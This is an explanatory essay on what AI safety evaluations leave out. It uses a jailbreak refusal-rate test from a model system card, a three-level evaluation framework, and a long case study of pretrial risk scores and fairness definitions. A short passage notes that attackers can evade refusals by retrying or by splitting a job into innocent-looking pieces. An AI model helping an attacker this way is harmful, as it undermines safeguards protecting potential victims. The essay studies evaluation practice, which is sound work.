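# Which Harms and People AI Safety Evaluations Leave Out, and Why

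## What a safety evaluation covers and what abstraction removes

An AI safety evaluation is a structured test or study meant to show whether an AI system could cause harm, and how much. AI companies run evaluations before they release a model and publish some of the results. Tests by a model's own developer are called first-party evaluations, and those by anyone else, such as government institutes, academics and outside auditors, are called third-party evaluations. The results help companies decide what to release and with which safeguards, and they make up much of the evidence available to regulators and the public.

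No evaluation covers every harm. Before testing starts, somebody has to decide which harms, people, settings and kinds of evidence to include, which is called scoping the evaluation. Critics argue that scoping tends to focus too much on the model and too little on the people around it. There are at least four competing explanations for why this would happen, but whether it does happen is a separate question.

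### One test and the choices inside it

Developers describe their tests in a system card, a document they publish about a model. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published on September 3, covers one of the company's most capable models. One test measures how often Astra refuses requests for hacking help that OpenAI's rules forbid, when those requests are worded to get around its refusals ("jailbreaks"). OpenAI reports that Astra refused 91.5% of them, against 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model. Out of a thousand such requests, that would mean 85 failures for Astra, compared with 410 for Sol.

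This test counts only forbidden help with hacking as harm, so Astra's score does not go down if it also refuses to help a hospital technician patch the hospital's own network. The people in the test are would-be attackers, who appear only as text, and their victims are left out. "Affected people" is a useful term for the wider group of everyone who bears a system's effects, whether or not they use it or are consulted.

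The evaluation leaves out parts of the real product. OpenAI also runs classifiers, separate programs that watch for abuse, and looks for bad actors after the fact, so a real attacker faces obstacles that the 91.5% refusal rate doesn't reflect. A real attacker can also keep trying, so the refusal rate per request doesn't measure how likely an attacker is to succeed eventually. If every attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of getting through, twenty attempts would give about an 83% chance of at least one success. Real attempts are not independent, so the true figure could be higher or lower.

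The test's evidence is a count of refusals, and a person or a program has to judge each reply. In a 2025 addendum to the GPT-5 system card, OpenAI described one method, in which another language model checks that the reply contains nothing OpenAI's policy disallows. This is fast and repeatable, and it makes the company's policy the working definition of harm. Such a score has construct validity to the degree that it measures what its users say it measures. A model might refuse nearly everything on the list and still help an attacker who splits the job into innocent-looking pieces. Counting refusals also requires no human research, which means collecting data directly from people by interview, survey, experiment or fieldwork.

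OpenAI's comparison of 91.5% with 59% shows improvement but does not set a threshold for how many failures are too many. Some companies set thresholds for the most severe risks in a frontier safety framework, a published policy that describes the risks they test for and what they will do if a threshold is reached.

Astra's refusal rate measures what the model will do when somebody asks, and measuring what a model can do requires a different test. Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, reports results from such tests in a 2026 system card. Claude Mythos 5.1 does substantially better than Claude Opus 5 on cyber evaluations such as ExploitBench and ExploitGym.

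### Three levels, and one wrong dose

Both companies' tests look at the model by itself. In *Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems*, Weidinger, Rauh and colleagues (2023) place such tests at the capability level and argue that they are necessary but cannot establish safety alone. They add two more levels. Human interaction covers what happens when people use the system, and systemic impact covers what happens to society, the economy and the environment once it is widely used. All thirteen authors worked at Google DeepMind, so this criticism comes from inside the industry.

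The idea draws heavily on safety engineering. In industries that handle hazardous materials, engineers used to check each part of a process and combine the results to judge the whole. This method suits a constrained process, but not one in which software and people interact freely.

Weidinger and colleagues illustrate the levels with misinformation, of which false medical advice is a convenient example. Suppose a parent asks a chatbot how much of a medicine to give a child with a fever.

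At the capability level, an evaluator asks the model a few thousand medical questions with known answers and counts the errors. The evaluator can repeat the questions in other languages, or about different kinds of patient, to see where the answers get worse. These tests are easy to rerun for each new version.

The error rate does not show whether anyone gets hurt. The parent might leave out the child's weight, misread a correct answer, or distrust a wrong one and call a pharmacist. So at the human interaction level, the evaluator recruits parents, gives some of them the chatbot and others their usual sources, and compares the doses they choose in a made-up case. This experiment can reveal over-reliance on fluent answers, or show that the system works well for some parents and badly for others. A study that ran for months might show parents checking the chatbot's answers less as they got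 used to it.

Systemic impact covers whether poisonings rise across a country, whether clinics get more or fewer calls, and whether people stop trusting official dosing advice. These effects depend heavily on what other help is available, since a chatbot's mistakes matter less where a nurse answers the phone in two minutes. A small study can also miss them. If one in every 100,000 conversations led to a serious overdose, a trial with 1,000 parents, one conversation each, would have about a 99% chance of recording none, while ten million conversations would produce about a hundred.

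(The EU AI Act's "systemic risk" sounds similar but is a narrower legal term: a large-scale risk specific to the most capable general-purpose models.)

A good result at one level does not guarantee a good result at the next. A model that makes more errors but flags uncertain answers could do less damage than a more accurate one whose answers nobody questions. Weidinger and colleagues want results from all three levels, but do not rank them or ask evaluators to take them in order. They found that existing evaluations cluster at the first level.

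### Black boxes

Testing a model by itself is an abstraction, meaning that it describes a system only by the details somebody has picked as relevant. *Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems* (Selbst, boyd and colleagues, 2019) describes the lesson that usually introduces computing students to the idea early on, in which a system is a black box specified only by its inputs, its outputs and the relation between them. For example, a function (a named piece of a program) might take a child's weight in kilograms and return a proportional dose. A programmer who uses the function needs to know only that much. Somebody else can rewrite the code inside it, and the rest of the program still works as long as the same weights give the same doses.

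Without abstraction, large programs would be nearly impossible to write, because every programmer would have to keep every line in mind. Machine learning depends on it too. The same method for sorting cases into two classes can predict loan defaults or reoffending, because the data for both problems comes as a table. Selbst and colleagues, who criticize how the field uses abstraction, still call it essential and credit it with machine learning's spread into so many areas of life.

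Treating a system as a black box hides where its inputs come from and where its outputs go, as well as how it works inside. Suppose a function calculates a drug dose from a patient's weight in kilograms, but a clinic's form records weight in pounds. A 20-kilogram child is entered as 44, and the function returns the dose for a 44-kilogram child, more than twice the right amount. The function has no bug and would pass every test its author wrote. Selbst and colleagues identify five errors that come from leaving out a system's social surroundings in this way.

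Everyone in this debate accepts some abstraction. *Abstracted Away* (Raman, Gallegos and Srivathsa, 2026) distinguishes grounded abstraction, where people deliberately choose what to omit for the purpose and setting at hand, from ungrounded abstraction, which drops details needed for the purpose and so either fails at its stated goal or puts somebody at risk. One of the paper's examples is a class assignment in which students removed statistical outliers from medical records before modeling insurance risk. Deleting a patient whose recorded weight is 7,000 kilograms would be grounded, since the entry must be a typing error. It would be ungrounded to delete a patient whose test results are unusual because of a rare illness. That may raise the model's average score, but the insurer would be using a model built without data on such patients.

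The distinction depends on what a measure is used for. Astra's refusal rate is well grounded as a measure of whether the model became harder to jailbreak, but ungrounded as a measure of whether the public is safe from AI-assisted hacking. Six days after publishing Astra's system card, OpenAI added a similar caution to the part on alignment tests (roughly, tests of whether the model behaves as its developers intend), noting that seeing no failures in the tests does not establish that the model is reliable across settings. The distinction also doesn't settle who gets to state the purpose. An insurer and a patient, for example, would describe the purpose of a risk model differently.

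### An anthropologist among the knowledge engineers

Science and technology studies (STS) covers who picks the relevant details and where they learned to pick them. The field studies how people make scientific and technical knowledge, who those people are, and what social effects follow. STS scholars often treat a technology and the people, institutions and rules through which it has its effects as a single sociotechnical system. One of their methods is fieldwork, in which a researcher visits a site, watches people, asks them questions, and compares what they do with what they report doing.

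The anthropologist Diana Forsythe studied AI laboratories in the late 1980s and early 1990s. The laboratories were building expert systems, programs meant to reproduce a specialist's judgment by applying formal rules. One well-known example, MYCIN, recommended antibiotics. "Knowledge engineers", usually graduate students, interviewed an expert in person and turned the expert's reasoning into simple mechanical steps. Roy's *Knowledge versus Knowledge Representation*, a paper for an MIT course on the history of computing, summarizes what Forsythe found.

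The engineers thought knowledge was easy to define. They saw it as a set of rules that held everywhere and that experts had in their heads and novices lacked. A social scientist would expect much of a doctor's knowledge to be in the routines of the ward, in who asks whom, and in things the doctor does without noticing. The engineers relied on interviews, which could not capture any of this, and did not watch experts at work. Most of the systems also used one expert to represent a whole field.

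Forsythe saw the same habit in the way the engineers described themselves. In *The construction of work in artificial intelligence* (1993), she reports that they used the word "work" very selectively and studied the experts' work just as selectively. She traced the finished systems' poor performance in real situations to the incomplete knowledge inside them, while the engineers saw a purely technical problem.

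Fieldwork like this is good at showing that a habit exists and how it operates, but weaker at showing what causes it. Roy accepts most of the observations but argues that the engineers came to think of knowledge as formal rules because their software required it in that form. Roy also points out that other AI researchers of the period were writing openly about what any representation of knowledge leaves out. If the software narrowed the engineers' idea of knowledge, the habit should have faded when the software fell out of use.

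Academic labs writing rules are also very different from companies testing language models. Selbst and colleagues, who name Forsythe among their forerunners, connect the two through education. They write that almost anyone educated in computer science or engineering has an ingrained drive to build tools that can be reused in any setting. That may well be right, but it is an observation by people who know the field, and they do not measure it.

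### Four explanations for a missing harm

Four possible explanations for why an evaluation leaves out a harm are technical training, difficulty of measurement, incentives, and deliberate priority. More than one can be true at once, but they predict different things.

According to the training account, evaluators leave out social context and power because their education taught them to treat these as somebody else's subject. The sign of this would be that the omitted harms never came up, rather than that evaluators considered and rejected them. If the account is right, evaluators will also keep this habit when they move from a university to a company or a government institute, and people with a different education will list different harms given the same money and deadline. The best evidence would be a study that followed students over several years and found that their concerns narrowed as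 they learned. Comparing engineers with everyone else would give much weaker evidence, since people with narrower concerns may simply have chosen engineering.

A harm may instead be missing because nobody knows how to measure it well. Weidinger and colleagues grant that systemic impacts are hard to assess, because societies are complex and noisy and some effects will not be known until after release. If this is the main reason, the missing harms should mostly be slow and diffuse, sociologists should also struggle to measure them, and evaluators should start testing for them soon after somebody publishes a workable test. This explanation is less likely if evaluators leave out a harm for years even though an easy test is available, or if they evaluate a harm that is very hard to measure.

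Incentives include money, law and politics. A company has strong reasons to test for whatever could get it sued, banned or embarrassed, and weaker reasons to look for harm to people who are not its customers. If these incentives shape evaluations, their scope should shift after a scandal, a lawsuit, an election or a new rule, even if the staff and methods stay the same. First-party evaluations should also be narrower than third-party ones in ways that suit the developer. Weidinger and colleagues hint at this when they suggest that capability tests dominate partly because companies publish them with major model announcements.

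Or the narrow scope may be deliberate and defensible. With few testers and little time before release, it may be right to prioritize harms that could kill thousands of people or that nobody could undo, particularly if other bodies already deal with discrimination or consumer protection. But anyone can give this justification afterwards. It would be much more convincing if the testers had written it down before testing, compared the harms, and stated which ones they were leaving out and who would handle them. It would also help if they kept to their priorities when doing so became inconvenient.

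The explanations for these omissions overlap in practice. An evaluator taught that only numbers count as measurement will consider many harms unmeasurable, including some that a week of interviews would have revealed, so the apparent difficulty of measuring them is partly a result of the evaluator's training. Which tests exist also depends on who was willing to pay for them. Because most omissions fit two or three of the explanations, the informative cases are those where only one factor changed, such as the employer, the law or the available test.

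## A pretrial risk score: five errors from leaving out the courtroom

After an arrest in the United States, a judge often takes only a few minutes to decide whether the defendant can go home to wait for trial or must first pay money bail. People who cannot pay stay in jail, though no court has convicted them. *Who decides?* (McKay, 2025) describes a Kentucky defendant who could not pay $7,500 and spent 83 days in jail. People can lose their jobs after even a few days in jail, and people in jail are more likely to plead guilty.

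Many courts give the judge a risk score, which predicts whether the defendant will miss court or face another arrest. Selbst and colleagues use these scores as the running example for their five errors, which they call traps. The scores are usually simple. McKay reproduces the one Kentucky used from March 2011 to July 2013, which had twelve yes-or-no questions worth up to 24 points in total. A charge for a new offense while another case was pending added seven points, and a prior felony conviction added one. Judges saw only whether the score was low (0 to 5), moderate (6 to 13) or high.

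### Three places to draw the boundary

Selbst and colleagues describe three frames, each of which draws a wider boundary around what an evaluator examines.

In the algorithmic frame, the evaluator takes a table of past defendants as given. Each row has facts known at arrest and a label for whether the defendant later missed court. The evaluator checks how well the score predicts the labels of people outside the table. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026), a review of research on these tools, reports results between 0.64 and 0.73 for six pretrial scores, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A result of 0.7 means that if you pick one defendant who missed court and one who didn't, the first has the higher score about 70% of the time. Fairness can't come up in this frame because the evaluator checks only how well the predictions fit the labels.

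The data frame includes the table itself, so the evaluator can compare racial groups and ask where the labels came from. Under Kentucky's rules, a defendant with no settled local address, no proven means of support, an old misdemeanor and a history of drug use scored seven points, a moderate risk, even if they had never missed a hearing. Three of those points came from address and means of support. Selbst and colleagues ask whether "failure to appear" is in practice a proxy for being poor. The labels also exist only for people whom judges released, since nobody knows whether a jailed defendant would have come to court. According to Selbst and colleagues, designers often make such choices implicitly, based on what data happened to be available. Data availability is a different explanation from training for what gets left out, and probably a common one.

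The sociotechnical frame adds the people and institutions that act on the score. A court decides whether to release someone, set bail or detain them, and the risk category is only one input to that decision. Selbst and colleagues argue that fairness is a property of the decision, so evaluating fairness has to include the judge.

### How judges can undo a guarantee

Leaving out the judge is an example of the framing error, which Selbst and colleagues define as failing to model the entire system over which a social criterion such as fairness is supposed to hold. A developer might promise that if a court uses certain cutoffs, its treatment of racial groups will differ by no more than some percentage, but this assumes that judges follow the score.

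In a hypothetical example, a court handles 1,000 Black and 1,000 white defendants, and the developer of its risk-scoring tool guarantees that recommended release rates for the two groups will differ by at most two percentage points. The tool meets the guarantee by recommending release for 700 Black and 720 white defendants. The judges accept every recommendation to detain, but they override the release recommendation for 25% of the 700 Black defendants and 10% of the 720 white defendants. They therefore release 525 Black and 648 white defendants, a gap of 12.3 percentage points.

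An auditor who tested only the tool would still find a gap of two points. The auditor would also be reassured to find that judges followed the tool in 88% of cases, but that overall rate doesn't show how unevenly they overrode it between groups. If the judges had overridden 20% of release recommendations in each group, the gap would have been 1.6 points.

*Ghosting the Machine* (2023), a study of judges' resistance to a risk tool, summarizes research on a similar case in Kentucky, where the state intended a pretrial score as a bail reform. The score increased racial disparities because judges ignored its lenient recommendations more often for Black defendants than for similar white defendants. In Virginia, judges who used a score at sentencing gave Black defendants harsher sentences than others with the same score. But overrides can also protect people. Young people in Virginia would have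 received longer sentences if judges had followed the score.

The best evidence comes from a randomized trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, which Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues ran and analyzed in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (2024). The judge saw recommendations from a widely used score, the Public Safety Assessment, in some cases but not others. The judge's decision matched the recommendation in 69.9% of the 943 cases where the judge didn't see it and 75.5% of the 948 cases where the judge did, a net change of about one decision in eighteen. Seeing the recommendation did not improve the judge's error rate. Following the tool every time would have produced more errors, especially cash bail for people who would have stayed out of trouble without it. An earlier analysis, *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020), found no substantial effect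 on racial differences in the judge's decisions.

So Selbst and colleagues were right that testing a score does not show how a court will use it. But the direction of the error varies. Overrides widened the racial gap in Kentucky, while the score made little difference to the gap in Dane County.

### Two definitions of fairness that conflict

The formalism error is to treat a mathematical definition as the full meaning of a social concept. Selbst and colleagues argue that fairness depends partly on procedure and context and is open to political disagreement, and that mathematics can't settle these issues. Their example is the dispute over COMPAS, a commercial risk score from Northpointe (now Equivant).

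*How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* (Larson, Mattu and colleagues, 2016), a ProPublica analysis, compared defendants' COMPAS scores with whether they reoffended over the next two years. The predictions were correct at similar rates, 63% for Black defendants and 59% for white defendants, but the types of error differed. Among defendants who did not reoffend, COMPAS had flagged 45% of Black defendants as higher risk, compared with 23% of white defendants. Among those who did reoffend, it had missed 28% of Black defendants and 48% of white defendants. Northpointe argued that the score was fair because it was equally accurate for both groups.

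The two sides were using different definitions. Under equal predictive value, flagged people have the same chance of reoffending in either group. Under equal error rates, people who would behave the same way have the same chance of being mislabeled in either group. An imperfect score can't satisfy both definitions if the groups reoffend at different rates, called base rates. The table shows this for two imaginary groups of 1,000 people, with two ways of scoring group B.

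| | Group A | Group B, equal predictive value | Group B, equal error rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reoffend | 500 | 400 | 400 |
| Reoffend, and flagged | 350 | 280 | 280 |
| Do not reoffend, but flagged | 150 | 120 | 180 |
| Predictive value (share of flagged people who reoffend) | 70% | 70% | 61% |
| False positive rate (share of non-reoffenders flagged) | 30% | 20% | 30% |
| False negative rate (share of reoffenders missed) | 30% | 30% | 30% |

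When a flag is equally predictive in both groups, a harmless person in group A is one and a half times as likely to be flagged as one in group B. Equalizing the error rates means flagging 60 more harmless people in group B, which makes a flag weaker evidence there than in group A.

The statistician Alexandra Chouldechova's paper *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (2017) gives the general rule:

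FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

Here p is the base rate, PPV is the predictive value, and FPR and FNR are the false positive and false negative rates. If two groups have the same PPV and FNR but different base rates, their false positive rates must differ, unless the flags are never wrong. In ProPublica's data, the base rates were 51% for Black defendants and 39% for white defendants. This difference alone would make the false positive rate about 1.6 times as high for Black defendants. The observed ratio was nearly two, mainly because COMPAS also missed a smaller share of Black reoffenders than of white reoffenders.

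The base rates are uncertain. *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) identifies a processing error that raised the overall reoffending rate in the data from 36.2% to 45.1%, although correcting it has little effect on the error rates. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi point out that studies usually count new arrests or convictions, which miss many crimes and depend partly on police resources. Some of the gap in base rates could therefore come from differences in policing. The equation would still hold for recorded reoffending, but a score that was fair by that measure might be unfair when judged against actual reoffending.

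The mathematical proof that the definitions of fairness conflict doesn't settle which one to give up. Selbst and colleagues compare a résumé screen, where a false positive wastes one of the employer's interviews, with a court, where it can keep a harmless person locked up. They suggest that equal false positive rates may matter most in court. In the earlier 2016 version of *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, Chouldechova similarly cautions that fairness is a social and ethical concept and that a score without predictive bias can still do unequal harm, depending on how people use it. Choosing which error rate to equalize also doesn't address procedure. A defendant might reasonably want to see the score, correct a mistake in it and have a lawyer dispute it in front of the judge.

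Researchers' habits have partly determined which definition is used. Most validation studies check only whether predictions are equally reliable across groups. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report that, by that standard, pretrial scores generally perform about as well for each racial group, though three of the eleven studies in one review found lower validity for defendants of color. They add that the assessment might have been different based on error rates, which researchers report less often.

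### Moving the score, living with it and doing without it

The portability error is to assume that a tool designed for one social setting will work in another. Even neighboring courts can differ enough for this to matter. The Intercept (2020) describes a man from Louisville who was living in a Kentucky county about an hour's drive away when police arrested him there. His lack of an official local address contributed to a moderate rating, and the judge set bail at $15,000. An hour's drive is a much larger obstacle for a defendant without a car, so the same answer to the same question can mean different things in different places.

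Selbst and colleagues blame this error on a computing culture that prizes reusable code. A small budget also gives a county reason to adopt an existing score. The Public Safety Assessment addresses part of the problem by separating prediction from advice. Ben-Michael and colleagues describe a further formula that combines the risk scores with information such as a jurisdiction's resources and tolerance for misbehavior to produce a recommendation. This adapts the recommendation, but not the risk scores, to local conditions.

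The ripple effect error is to overlook how a new tool changes the behavior and values of the system it enters. Kentucky is an unusually clean example because in June 2011 its legislature recommended no money bail for low- and moderate-risk defendants, while the calculation of the risk score stayed the same. Albright (2025), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, compared cases on either side of the cutoff between moderate and high risk, before and after the law. The recommendation alone made lenient bail decisions 30–40% more common in marginal cases. Judges have a reason to be harsh, because releasing someone can turn out to be visibly wrong, while a judge who sets bail that the defendant can't pay never finds out whether it was necessary. Albright's explanation for the change is that judges who follow a recommendation can share the blame if something goes wrong.

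An evaluator who tested only the score would have found nothing new in June 2011. This ripple was also the one that lawmakers wanted, though it didn't go as far as they might have hoped. The American Constitution Society (2018) reports that the release rate for low- and moderate-risk defendants rose only from 63% to 67% after Kentucky made risk assessment mandatory. If judges had always followed the recommendations, it would have risen by 37 points. (Release rates and lenient bail decisions measure different things, because some defendants pay bail and go home.)

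Selbst and colleagues also warn of unwelcome side effects. COMPAS drew partly on a questionnaire that asked defendants, for example, how many of their friends had been arrested, and defendants could easily lie. A score that predicts danger may lead courts to care less about rehabilitation, which has no score. Officials elected on a promise to be tough could take a tool meant to get people out of jail and use it to keep them there. These warnings are plausible, but the paper has no data on how often they come true.

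The solutionism error is failing to recognize that the best solution may not involve technology. For pretrial detention, one alternative is to release people charged with non-violent crimes by default. If most people who miss court forget the date or can't get there, reminders and bus fare might help more than any prediction. Selbst and colleagues want designers to compare a proposed score with such policies and with the judges' existing practice before building it.

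That comparison can favor an algorithm over leaving things alone. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe a simulation by Kleinberg and colleagues in which an algorithm chose whom to release. It could reduce crime by up to 24.7% or incarceration by up to 41.9%, while also shrinking racial disparities. But the simulated algorithm replaced the judges, whereas real scores are only advice to them. Stevenson and Doleac (2024), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, found that Virginia's sentencing score led to no detectable gains in public safety or reductions in incarceration, because judges systematically deviated from it. The charge of solutionism therefore seems stronger against advisory scores as courts have used them than against prediction in general.

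### A model with no single courtroom

A risk score is used for one task, while a language model might be used to draft an email, explain a medical scan and write code. The five errors still apply to safety tests of language models, but not equally well.

The framing error carries over most directly. GPT-6 Astra's 91.5% refusal rate describes the model alone, just as the two-point gap in the example describes the score alone. In court, though, judges act on the score by choosing among a few options, and clerks record their choices. A chatbot's users can do almost anything with an answer, and usually nobody records it. When the model carries out a task itself as an agent, the analogy is weaker for the opposite reason. Nobody has to act on the output before it has consequences, so a test of the model captures more of what matters.

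Portability is harder to call an error when a product is meant to work everywhere. In *The Impossibility of Fair LLMs*, Anthis, Lum and colleagues (2024) argue that such broad use makes general guarantees of fairness unattainable. Developers can check a risk score against the population of one jurisdiction, but a language model has no identifiable target population. Different uses also call for different information, since a lender should ignore an applicant's sex but a doctor often needs to know a patient's. Anthis and colleagues present this as a conceptual argument rather than a mathematical proof, and allow that a new framework might get around it.

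Whether a chatbot's tone is acceptable also depends on the setting. *Science and Technology Studies*, an online teaching chapter on the five errors, gives the example of a chatbot built for snarky replies, which might be funny on a gaming platform but offensive on a loan application website. Some harms, though, hardly depend on the setting. Working instructions for making a nerve agent are dangerous in almost any country or conversation, so a test for them is useful in almost all settings. It is therefore reasonable for developers to test for such harms first.

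People make the formalism error whenever they read a refusal rate as a measure of safety. But the impossibility result doesn't transfer, because it requires a yes-or-no prediction, separate groups and a recorded outcome. Refusing hacking requests involves a looser trade-off. A model that turns away more attackers may also turn away more defenders, but one that is better at telling them apart can turn away more attackers and fewer defenders.

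Ripple effects may well be larger for chatbots than for risk scores. Attackers reword their requests, and ordinary users may stop checking the answers. The researchers in Dane County could measure the score's effect because they controlled when the judge saw it. A chatbot's developer has similar control and could, for example, show a warning to a random half of users. Outside researchers can't do this without the company's help.

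As for solutionism, a county can decline to adopt a risk score, but no single body decides whether a general-purpose model is used. The developer decides whether to release it, and then each hospital, school and court decides whether to use it. A test before release mostly informs the developer's decision.

Anthis and colleagues recommend that evaluators work with the people involved to study one use at a time, much as one might study a risk score in a particular courtroom. They also recommend that companies share data on how people use their models. They admit that no realistic amount of effort could cover every combination of population, use and sensitive attribute. They suggest using AI to do more of the evaluating, though this risks repeating the AI's blind spots.

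### How much context is enough?

Every evaluation omits something, so the hard part is showing that an omission matters. Selbst and colleagues accept that including everyone and everything around a tool would eliminate the benefits of abstraction. They ask researchers to draw a boundary that contains at least one technical and one social element, and to state where it lies.

This leaves open which social elements to include. A sensible rule would be to include any that could plausibly reverse the conclusion. That would cover judges' overrides, which turned a two-point gap into a twelve-point one in the example, but probably not the clerk's filing system.

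A wider frame may also be impossible to test. Selbst and colleagues concede that some social systems are too complex to model, and that when there is little evidence, approximations are as likely to make things worse as better. They advise against introducing the technology in such cases. That standard is demanding, because judges without a risk score are also hard to model, and choosing to leave them without one also harms people.

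The Dane County trial is a better reply, because the researchers didn't need to model the judge's mind. They could randomize whether the judge received the score and count what happened. Selbst and colleagues also suggest pilot studies to learn whether judges will follow a score. Such studies are slow, though. The 2020 analysis used preliminary data, and the 2024 analysis still used interim data. The results also cover only one score in one county, and Dyevre and Shahvaroughi caution that high-quality studies exist for only a few tools, mostly in the United States.

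The objection that the paper offers more diagnosis than method is largely correct. It mainly proposes that designers consider the errors in reverse order. They first ask whether any technical tool is appropriate, then how it would change its surroundings, whether it can handle a full idea of fairness, whether it suits the local context, and finally whether the analysis includes the relevant people. They can stop at any point, and they publish what they found as limitations of the work. Selbst and colleagues consider even a clear statement of those limitations worthwhile for researchers with no access to a court. But the paper doesn't define a satisfactory answer to any of the questions, and two careful teams could answer them differently.

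Later authors have tried to fill this gap. Martin, Prabhakaran and colleagues (2020), in *Extending the Machine Learning Abstraction Boundary*, propose modeling the society around a product as a complex adaptive system, using causal theories from people with different points of view. Four of the five authors worked at Google or DeepMind. *AI Development for the Public Interest* (2021) highlights research on recourse and contestability (ways for people to change or challenge how a system classifies them), which takes their reactions into account. *A Sociotechnical View of Algorithmic Fairness* (2021) argues that nobody can trace unfairness to a single component, and mostly proposes directions for research.

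Little is known about whether any of this changes what designers do. Teachers have adopted the five errors as course material, but there appears to be no published experiment comparing tools built by teams that worked through the errors with tools built by teams that did not. The studies from Kentucky, Virginia and Wisconsin test the paper's claims about judges, not its advice to designers.

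## Engineering and computing courses: what students learn to set aside

Selbst and colleagues trace the five abstraction errors partly to habits that people pick up in computing courses. A few researchers have looked more closely at what technical courses teach. One surveyed engineering students for several years, others observed programming courses or tried teaching them differently, and some wrote about how their own training affected them.

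### Four beliefs that weakened

In *Culture of Disengagement in Engineering Education?* (2014), Erin Cech, a sociologist who also studied electrical engineering, concludes that engineering students graduate less concerned about public welfare than when they arrived. Cech surveyed 326 students at four US colleges in their first year, again in their third or fourth, and 18 months after graduation if they had gone into engineering jobs. Cech's slides on the study show that 55% of the students attended the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). The rest were at Olin, which teaches only engineering; Smith, a women's college; and the University of Massachusetts Amherst.

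She tracked four beliefs. For the first three, students rated how important it is for a successful career to take professional and ethical duties seriously, to understand the consequences of technology, and to know how people use machines. The fourth, "social consciousness", combines students' ratings of how much four goals matter to them personally: improving society, being active in the community, promoting racial understanding, and helping people in need.

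All four declined. *Trained to Disengage?* (Cech, 2010), an earlier version of the analysis, gives the averages for 245 students who started in 2003.

| Belief | First year | Later | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Professional and ethical responsibilities | 4.31 | 4.19 | −0.12 |
| Understanding the consequences of technology | 4.39 | 3.94 | −0.45 |
| Understanding how people use machines | 4.28 | 3.55 | −0.73 |
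| Social consciousness | 2.90 | 2.72 | −0.18 |

The later figure is from the third year for career beliefs and the fourth year for social consciousness. Career beliefs are rated from 1 to 5, but the 2010 paper is inconsistent about whether the social consciousness scale has four points or five. A drop of 0.73 is equivalent to about three-quarters of the students moving down one point and the rest not changing. The drop for professional responsibilities is equivalent to about one student in eight moving down one point. Within social consciousness, the score for promoting racial understanding fell by 0.39, while the score for improving society fell by only 0.08.

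In *Does Engineering School Lower Student Concern for Public Welfare?* (2014), Cech told the National Society of Professional Engineers' magazine that scores on all four measures were significantly lower in the later surveys than in the first year. So starting work doesn't seem to have restored the concern students lost in college.

The belief that fell most, about how people use machines, is the one closest to what evaluators need to test how people interact with an AI system. But the career questions have a construct validity problem because they ask what makes a career successful, which isn't the same as what the student cares about. A student who spent two summers at a firm that promoted its fastest programmers might lower all three ratings without caring less about the public. The one measure of students' own values fell much less than two of the three career ratings.

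### What the programs emphasized

Cech also asked students how important various subjects were to their program, on a scale from 1 to 4, where 3 meant "somewhat important". First-year students in the 2010 analysis gave 3.73 to foundations in math and science and 3.46 to innovation. They gave 3.08 to a broad education in the humanities and social sciences, 2.91 to the policy implications of engineering, and 2.81 to ethical and social issues. By the third year, the rating for policy had dropped to 2.68, while the rating for ethical and social issues had risen slightly to 2.95. Students were therefore describing programs that gave ethics some attention, though less than any technical subject.

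Students who reported more emphasis on ethics ended up more concerned about public welfare. In the larger sample, one extra point of emphasis on ethical and social issues was associated with later scores 0.26 to 0.35 points higher on each of the four beliefs. Cech's 2010 paper calls the lack of emphasis a cause of the decline, which seems too strong. Students rated the emphasis themselves, and those who already cared about ethics may have noticed it more in lectures. In the 2010 analysis, first-year emphasis did not predict changes in the belief that fell most. The statistical models also explained only about 5% of the variation in how much students' combined scores changed.

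Differences between the colleges also provide little support for the causal claim. Olin and Smith had new programs that explicitly tried to emphasize ethical engagement, but their students' later beliefs were close to those of MIT students, except that Smith students rated professional responsibilities about half a point higher.

Cech's explanation is a "culture of disengagement" that extends well beyond individual programs and rests on three beliefs. The first, depoliticization, is that engineers can and should keep social and political issues out of technical work. A homework problem might have students calculate the thickness of a bridge's beams from its load, without mentioning the neighborhood the road will cut in half. The second is that technical and social skills are separate, and that technical skills are worth more. The third, meritocracy, is that people succeed through talent and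 effort, and that those who don't succeed must lack them. Cech points out that if poverty is the fault of the poor, it is unclear why engineers should do anything about it.

These beliefs could narrow a safety evaluation. An evaluator who held the first might leave discrimination out of a test plan because it seemed political, and one who held the third might blame users for being misled by a chatbot. But none of the survey questions Cech lists covers the three beliefs, so they are her interpretation of the decline, not something she measured.

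Her example from AI comes from a graduate student, who told her about a lab developing facial recognition software to teach autistic children to read emotions. When high school students from a lower-income area visited, several couldn't get it to work, and one remarked that it didn't work on Black people. Everyone in the lab was white, and nobody had thought to test it on anyone with darker skin. The training account predicts this kind of oversight, but an all-white lab of sociologists might have missed the problem too, so the example may reflect who was in the lab more than what they had studied.

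### Was it the engineering degree?

Cech did not survey students in other majors, and history students may also become less idealistic between 18 and 22. If their rating for understanding the consequences of technology had fallen by 0.40, engineering would account for only 0.05 of the engineering students' 0.45-point decline. Cech acknowledges that friends, campus life and other classes can change students' beliefs, and hoped to isolate the effect of engineering by using ratings of program emphasis. This isn't reliable, because the same students rated both their program's emphasis and their own beliefs.

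Selection is a weaker objection. People with narrower concerns may well choose engineering, but that can't explain the decline, because Cech compared students with their own earlier answers. Selection does affect whom the result describes, since the 2010 analysis included only students who stayed in engineering. It would miss anyone who switched subjects because engineering felt too narrow. Cech also suspects that some students who resist the culture leave the profession after graduating. The profession's concerns can therefore narrow because of who leaves, even if its courses change nobody's mind.

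The data are also old. The students in the 2010 analysis started college in 2003, so their answers are a poor guide to what a computing student learns in 2026.

Later studies fill only some of these gaps. In *Defining a Successful Engineering Career*, Frye and Streiner (2026) asked 1,675 first-year engineering students in the United States, the Netherlands and China Cech's three career questions between 2021 and 2024. Students who had encountered ethics within other courses gave higher ratings on all three. For professional and ethical responsibilities, their odds of giving a higher rating were 1.76 times those of other students. Taking a general ethics or philosophy course made no detectable difference. These results fit Cech's advice to include questions about public welfare in ordinary technical homework, though students were not randomly assigned to either kind of teaching.

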